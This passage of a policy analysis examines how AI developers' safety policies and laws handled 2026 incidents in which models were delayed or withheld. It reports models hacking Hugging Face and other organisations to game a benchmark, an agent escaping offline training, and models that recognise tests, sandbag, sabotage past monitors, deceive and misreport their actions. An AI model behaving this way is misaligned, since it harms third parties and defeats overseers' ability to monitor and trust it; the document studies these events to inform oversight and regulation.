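| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from each threshold; allows six months between full assessments, up from three; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
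| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause alone; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
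| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires disclosure of redactions |

Version 2.0 followed a review of the policy's first year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, and that it did not design the tests in one field to establish the required safety margin. It judged the added risk minimal. The new version doubled the time between assessments and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but in each case the company responded to a missed requirement partly by relaxing it.

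Anthropic released version 2.2 in the same month that it first activated ASL-3. It explained that the weapons risk at this level came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen because someone tricked the filters than because an employee stole the model. That argument is substantive, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the company needed to meet it.

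Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For example, it recommends that any developer who reaches the threshold for automated AI research make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold mostly describes work it will do, rather than how safe its models must be. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment, improve its attacks on its own filters, and publish the results.

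In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The policy keeps the requirement in METR's escape clause to disclose the company's reasoning, but not the requirement to declare that its development is no longer safe.

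### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had spent about a year pushing for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the original idea was meant to make companies work urgently on protections, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim. He now thinks that he and METR overestimated how much tests of AI capabilities would reveal and how willing politicians would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe.

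Karnofsky's best evidence that the old policy worked is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers about weapons, largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Teams with different managers and priorities had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap, handle complaints from blocked customers, decide whom to exempt, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models this well without a very similar policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

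The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security, especially in limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many ordinary weaknesses. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

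The level after ASL-3 was much harder to reach. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need it within two years. RAND, a US research organisation, has described the highest of its own security levels as currently impossible to achieve. According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had helped Anthropic reach ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The prospect of having to stop also created the pressure on risk assessments that he describes, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

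He also argues that rigid commitments become outdated. A firm promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted the future well. If it hasn't, the promise can divert safety staff from more useful work, encourage people to meet the letter of a rule they think is silly, and turn colleagues against safety in general. He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, and suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal record will go faster than one trying to beat the world record.

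The Roadmap is meant to supply such targets, and the first results are encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. However, Anthropic assessed its own success and had chosen a goal it thought achievable.

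Karnofsky's success story, the jailbreak protections, can also be used against his argument, because they were developed under the old policy, when Anthropic had said it would not deploy a dangerous model without them. He thinks the publicly declared goal was mostly responsible for them, and that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will provide enough pressure from now on. He admits that this is an open question. He also says that a goal nobody can reach may be useless, but that is a reason to replace the ASL-4 requirements with reachable ones, not a reason for development to continue unaffected when a company misses a reachable requirement.

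Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a voluntary policy, so he sees little harm in companies admitting it. If he is right, the change gave up little real protection, and nobody should rely on such policies to control the pace of AI development. He agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

### The threshold that Anthropic crossed in November

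Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic reached the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, with two years' worth happening in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of about 81 times.

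Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. In July it excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI restores it to that speed, then AI is doubling the pace, but the threshold is not met because overall progress has not accelerated. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, but less sense for oversight, since a company that owes half its progress to AI needs to check that work whether or not overall progress is accelerating.

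METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company told them it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that the models it had observed were not the reason. On 9 November it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

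Anthropic deserves some credit for making this determination before the evidence from any one model forced it to. The revisions had left the threshold reachable, but with strong competitors close behind, crossing it did not clearly require the company to delay anything. Later that month Anthropic announced two voluntary steps, a short waiting period and a postponed training run, which Amodei hopes to formalise. It is also considering another update to the policy to keep humans in control of development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

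Karnofsky writes that under the old policy, declaring the higher AI research threshold crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. The company might still have avoided this, because the old and new definitions of the threshold are not identical and it could have revised the policy in November instead of February. Karnofsky had considered waiting until the last moment to revise it, but thought that dropping the promise just as it began to apply would look much worse than a revision explained on principle.

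### Should companies keep their old promises?

Critics reply that a threshold is no use if a company can rewrite it as its models approach it. In an exchange covered in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed version 3.0 among several reasons to doubt Anthropic, because it abandoned the commitment to slow or stop alone. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker document for legal compliance that contained nothing binding about internal deployment. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices the company had made, including its strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about what it will do when safety would mean giving up its position in the race, which is when a binding promise would be most valuable.

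Michael Dickens has proposed "retroactive if-then commitments" to deal with shifting standards. Companies should act as if they had written their commitments several years ago, and adopt the protections they would have promised then. This would counter the tendency to get used to each new capability. Someone drafting a rule in 2020 might well have said that all further training should stop if an AI system broke out of a test and hacked another company. When a system did this in 2026, the industry had no such rule.

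One weakness of a retroactive rule is that nobody can say what people would have promised in 2020. Someone who supports a halt and someone who supports faster progress will imagine very different rules. Old rules can also be wrong. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had described did not justify those protections, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. A retroactive rule would have kept the original requirement, which was more cautious but may have been a mistake.

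Anthropic has published its earlier promises, so it could state in each Risk Report what version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy would have required of its current models, and explain why it no longer thinks those requirements are right. A company could also agree that any weaker rule will apply only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. It could still correct its mistakes, but it could not loosen a rule to excuse a model it was already building.

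## Cases in which a company delayed, withheld or released a model

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training runs, so readers can compare their written policies with what they did. The companies made all of these decisions themselves.

| Decision | What the company measured or observed | Threshold written beforehand? | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | None for hacking | General release | February to June |
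| Pausing OpenAI's training in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in, then a possible Critical rating | Only for the rating | Reinforcement learning, including the largest run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Delaying, then releasing, GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability | Yes | Parts of development, then release | About four weeks |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its permissions | A bar that OpenAI did not publish | Release | Indefinitely |
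| Postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run | Alignment and security in general | A standard that Anthropic did not publish | Pretraining | At least six weeks |

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies because a model that finds critical software flaws can also exploit them (MacRumors, 2026). These companies, including Apple, could look for flaws in their own products and fix them before attackers had a comparable tool. How much such a head start helps depends on how fast people can fix the flaws. By August, Apple had limited submissions to its reward programme for people who report flaws because it was struggling with the volume.

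Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for hacking, so the company appears to have held Mythos back on a general judgement of what the model could do. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had withheld it from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's record at the time, and outsiders cannot check the size of the lead.

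The Next Web reports that Anthropic released a version of the model four days before filing for its stock market listing. This doesn't prove that the listing determined the release date, though the timing invites suspicion. In June the US government intervened over a jailbreak posted on X that allegedly got past the safety controls of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities" and sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate. An agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks would make such disputes easier to settle. OpenAI is now working on one with others in the industry, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

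### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own AI had broken in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. AI as Normal Technology describes how hundreds of agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was grading them. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, Fortune (2026) reports.

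Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Its internal monitoring had focused on frontier training runs and employees' everyday use of frontier models, and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools.

No written threshold covered the break-in by the models, because the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework describe models' capabilities rather than their actions. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. A company could therefore have followed the framework and still run this test with poor containment. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in August, when it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the framework provides.

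Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A rule that made each company slow down once its incidents became public would have applied to Google four months late.

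### OpenAI's training pause

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let individual workloads resume as they met new security requirements. For two weeks, it also paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

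OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for slowing down: the break-in and Astra, a separate model that had taken no part in it. On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. OpenAI was applying a conditional rule. It did not wait for proof of the dangerous ability but acted when it could no longer exclude it, as Anthropic had done when it activated ASL-3.

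OpenAI's hold on its largest training run depended more on judgement. Altman told Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that OpenAI was studying "various degrees of misalignment" during the hold. In a post quoted by SmarterX, he wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after tightening the requirements for the training environment. If the hold began no earlier than mid-July, when Hugging Face detected the intrusion, it lasted at most six and a half weeks. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold slowed those versions more than the model OpenAI was about to release.

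The most useful change during the pause was a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is also an if-then rule, but it applies to a single run and does not depend on a forecast of catastrophe. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it watches.

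On 20 September, soon after the rule was introduced, an agent meant to be training offline exploited a weakness in the system that translates internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes but that about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff took far longer than the rule allows. OpenAI then halted training, tests and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

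Outsiders may know little about a pause while it is happening, as Anthropic's summer pause shows. Days before OpenAI's announcement in August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its July incidents. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and those teams had to meet set security criteria before returning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some of the riskiest training was still on hold.

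### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. Since the model might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened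 browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system starting from an ordinary user's permissions.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company could have argued that the model was still below the threshold, because the framework does not define "many" systems and OpenAI's public account describes successful attacks on only a few.

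The framework then required OpenAI to show that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for Sol, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore added other filters and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

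The evidence on whether Astra would misbehave on its own was much weaker. Rodriguez explains that the outside testers who could not tell whether it was safe had found that it recognised around half of their tests. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less.

On the day of the launch, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

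OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that Astra did these things under instruction and otherwise behaved better than Sol. It tested both models with traps based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the flags are hard to interpret if Astra is better at avoiding them, because the count would also halve if both models misbehaved equally and the monitor caught half as much of Astra's misbehaviour.

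In AISI's tests, by contrast, Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software that other programs depend on, according to Mint. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave better in one kind of situation and worse in another. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and a regulator who had seen only one set of tests could have reached the wrong overall conclusion.

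OpenAI's written threshold for hacking ability delayed parts of the work on Astra and led to restrictions on who could use the model for what. OpenAI had no comparable threshold for how much evidence of good behaviour it needed, so inconclusive results did not stop the release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

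In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It continued with tasks when it should have asked the user, and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also less likely to leave difficult work unfinished. These findings may be connected, since an agent that keeps working despite obstacles may also disregard rules that stand in its way. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find.

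This is the clearest case in which test results about a model's propensities stopped a release. It also partly answers the complaint that companies act only after a public embarrassment, because OpenAI cancelled a planned launch over faults that its own testers had found. But OpenAI has not said what score would have been good enough for release. The decision did not stop the research behind the product, since OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the faults and keep refining the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

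The comparison with the predecessor suggests a simple rule that OpenAI could have published in advance: a new model must not behave worse than the last. The rule would need a margin for chance, because if two models both have a true misbehaviour rate of 5 percent, the newer one will look worse about half the time. Comparing every new model with the best earlier one would also be safer, since small declines between versions could otherwise add up.

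### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He adds that the delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

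Anthropic's written threshold for automated AI research also doesn't seem to have prompted the delay. The company told investors on 10 November that it had met that threshold. According to Tech Trenches, it had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October a decision to delay pretraining by "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it at least two weeks before declaring the threshold met. The same rapid progress may still have influenced both the delay and the declaration.

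Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing some outside software with its own. Before adopting major new training methods, it will assess whether they make models less safe or harder to monitor. Amodei also says the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

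Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic's schedule changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter notes that Anthropic is also making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers away from capability work. Because false statements to investors carry legal risk, as Tech Trenches points out, the prospectus makes it more likely that Anthropic did postpone something, but it does not show how much faster the company would otherwise have moved.

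### Strong models kept for internal use

A week before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. By her account, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

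The employees had two main concerns, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The first was that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward by going around the rules. The second was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* adds that staff found the systems difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

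Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle option of offering them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

Withholding the models from release would protect the public from misuse, but it would not limit how the companies themselves used them. OpenAI was testing the models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, and it was still training the agent that got online in September. The public would also know less about what the withheld models could do. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down even when that was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could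 slow its releases.

The report is important evidence that many insiders are worried, but a regulator could not base a threshold on it. The sources are anonymous, the press accounts give no failure rates, and the employees most willing to speak to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues. Embedded evaluators could test the claims by examining the unreleased models and publishing how often staff lost control of them.

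### Measurements, incidents and judgement

Astra's delay is the only one of these cases that clearly followed from a threshold written in advance. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of test results, but outsiders could not see the standard it applied. The training pauses of July and September followed incidents that no published policy had named as triggers. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do but had no threshold for those capabilities.

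Amodei attributes Anthropic's six-week delay to a general standard rather than to any particular result, so it is weak evidence for measured triggers. It is better evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes slow down on general grounds. People who want a slowdown now could cite it, since a rule triggered only by a test result or an incident would not have required the delay.

The delays whose end is known were also fairly short, and companies used most of them for work they already knew how to do, such as isolating their computers and training models to refuse more requests. These delays don't show what a company would do about a problem that took two years to solve. In the closest case, OpenAI could not determine within weeks whether Astra behaved well only because it recognised its tests, and it released the model.

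## What the law requires and what has been proposed

Companies can rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause alone, so people who want a dependable conditional rule look to legislation. But some laws only require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, which means that a company that promises little has little to obey. A law makes the pace of development depend on measured risk only if it also limits what a company may do when the risk is too high. The main laws and proposals differ a great deal on this point:

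| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | What happens if a model is too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force, with fines possible since August | The developer, though the European Commission can object | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, and the Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | Whatever the developer's own policy requires |
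| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | Whatever the developer's own policy requires |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer | The developer promises to fix the problem |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Proposal | A government agency | The agency can block training or deployment |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Before Congress | Congress and a new department | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced development until there are federal rules |

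### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains most of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter. Signing the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

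A company that signs must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. It must describe the protections each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. During development it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute. It must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts the model on the EU market.

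Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and attackers who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so a company could choose one far smaller than the current rate of progress warrants.

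Measure 4.2 allows the company to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the protections and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or if they are all safe. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company with careless rivals, though a company might try to write one into its definition of acceptable risk.

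The Code's main weakness is that it lets each company define acceptable risk. The company must justify its criteria and give an unredacted copy of its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. But the Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions and both claim to have followed it. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard for risk management far higher than current industry practice.

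The Code also requires a company to review its framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks from one of its models are unacceptable, even if the incident involved another company's similar model. Anthropic or Google could therefore have had to review their own frameworks after the Hugging Face break-in. A company would have to slow down only if, after the review, it judged a risk to be unacceptable.

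### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

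The Commission is now using the first of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these inadequate and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

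Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal cases against both companies that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). These would be the first such cases, so nobody yet knows how willing the Commission is to restrict a leading model.

### Does the Act cover models under test?

The cases may depend on Article 2(8), which excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's tests. Their argument is strong for the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

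The opposite argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Code also calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines that life begins with the main pretraining run. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a closed test does not obviously fit.

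One possible reading that reconciles the two articles is that a company has to deal with the risks of development for any model it sells in the EU, but not for a model it never sells there. This would cover much of the work on commercial models, but not a model that a company kept in California and used only to build its successor. People worried about AI research automation care most about that case.

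Even if the Commission wins this argument, its clearest powers concern the EU market. The Act gives it no explicit power to stop a training run, although the Commission might argue that stopping one was necessary to reduce a serious risk. If the EU restricted sales of a model, the company could also release it elsewhere and keep training the next one. The EU can make this expensive because Europe is a large market, but that does not give it control over the pace of development.

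### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will evade its oversight.

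SB 53 does not specify any threshold or forbid the release of a dangerous model. It lets the state enforce a conditional rule only if a company has written that rule into its own framework. If the company commits to delaying a model with inadequate safeguards, the state can penalise it for breaking that commitment. If it commits only to having senior staff consider the evidence, it complies once they have done so. A company may also change its framework, including by removing such a rule, as long as it publishes any major change and its reasons within 30 days.

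This gives companies a reason to promise less in the legal document than elsewhere. thezvi takes Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as evidence that companies will submit one version for the law and use another "for real". But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state might still have a case against a company that misrepresented what it was doing under its other policy.

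The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company that expected to gain a month's lead by ignoring its framework would worry more about its reputation or lawsuits than about the fine.

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and the part about models that deceive their developers applies only when there is evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in physically injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under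 this law.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The amended act follows SB 53 closely. Companies will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

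California had already rejected a similar ban in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A drawback of such bans is that "unreasonable risk" is vague, so a developer might not know whether it had broken the law until a court decided. The bans would have let prosecutors challenge the release of a model like GPT-6 Astra, which outside testers could not declare safe. Under the laws that California and New York did adopt, a prosecutor has to show that the company broke its own rules or failed to disclose something.

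### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Accord's title does not refer to AI far beyond human ability.

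The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. At each company, an internal team is supposed to check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

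The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. It also sets no threshold at which a company must delay anything, so if an auditor reported that a company's controls were failing, the company could keep training its next model while it fixed them.

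Under the Accord, the companies themselves will meet regularly to set standards and agree on best practices. If the standards included measurable limits, the Accord could become the basis for a conditional rule. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the Accord's text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

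### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The law would require companies to admit embedded evaluators and to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

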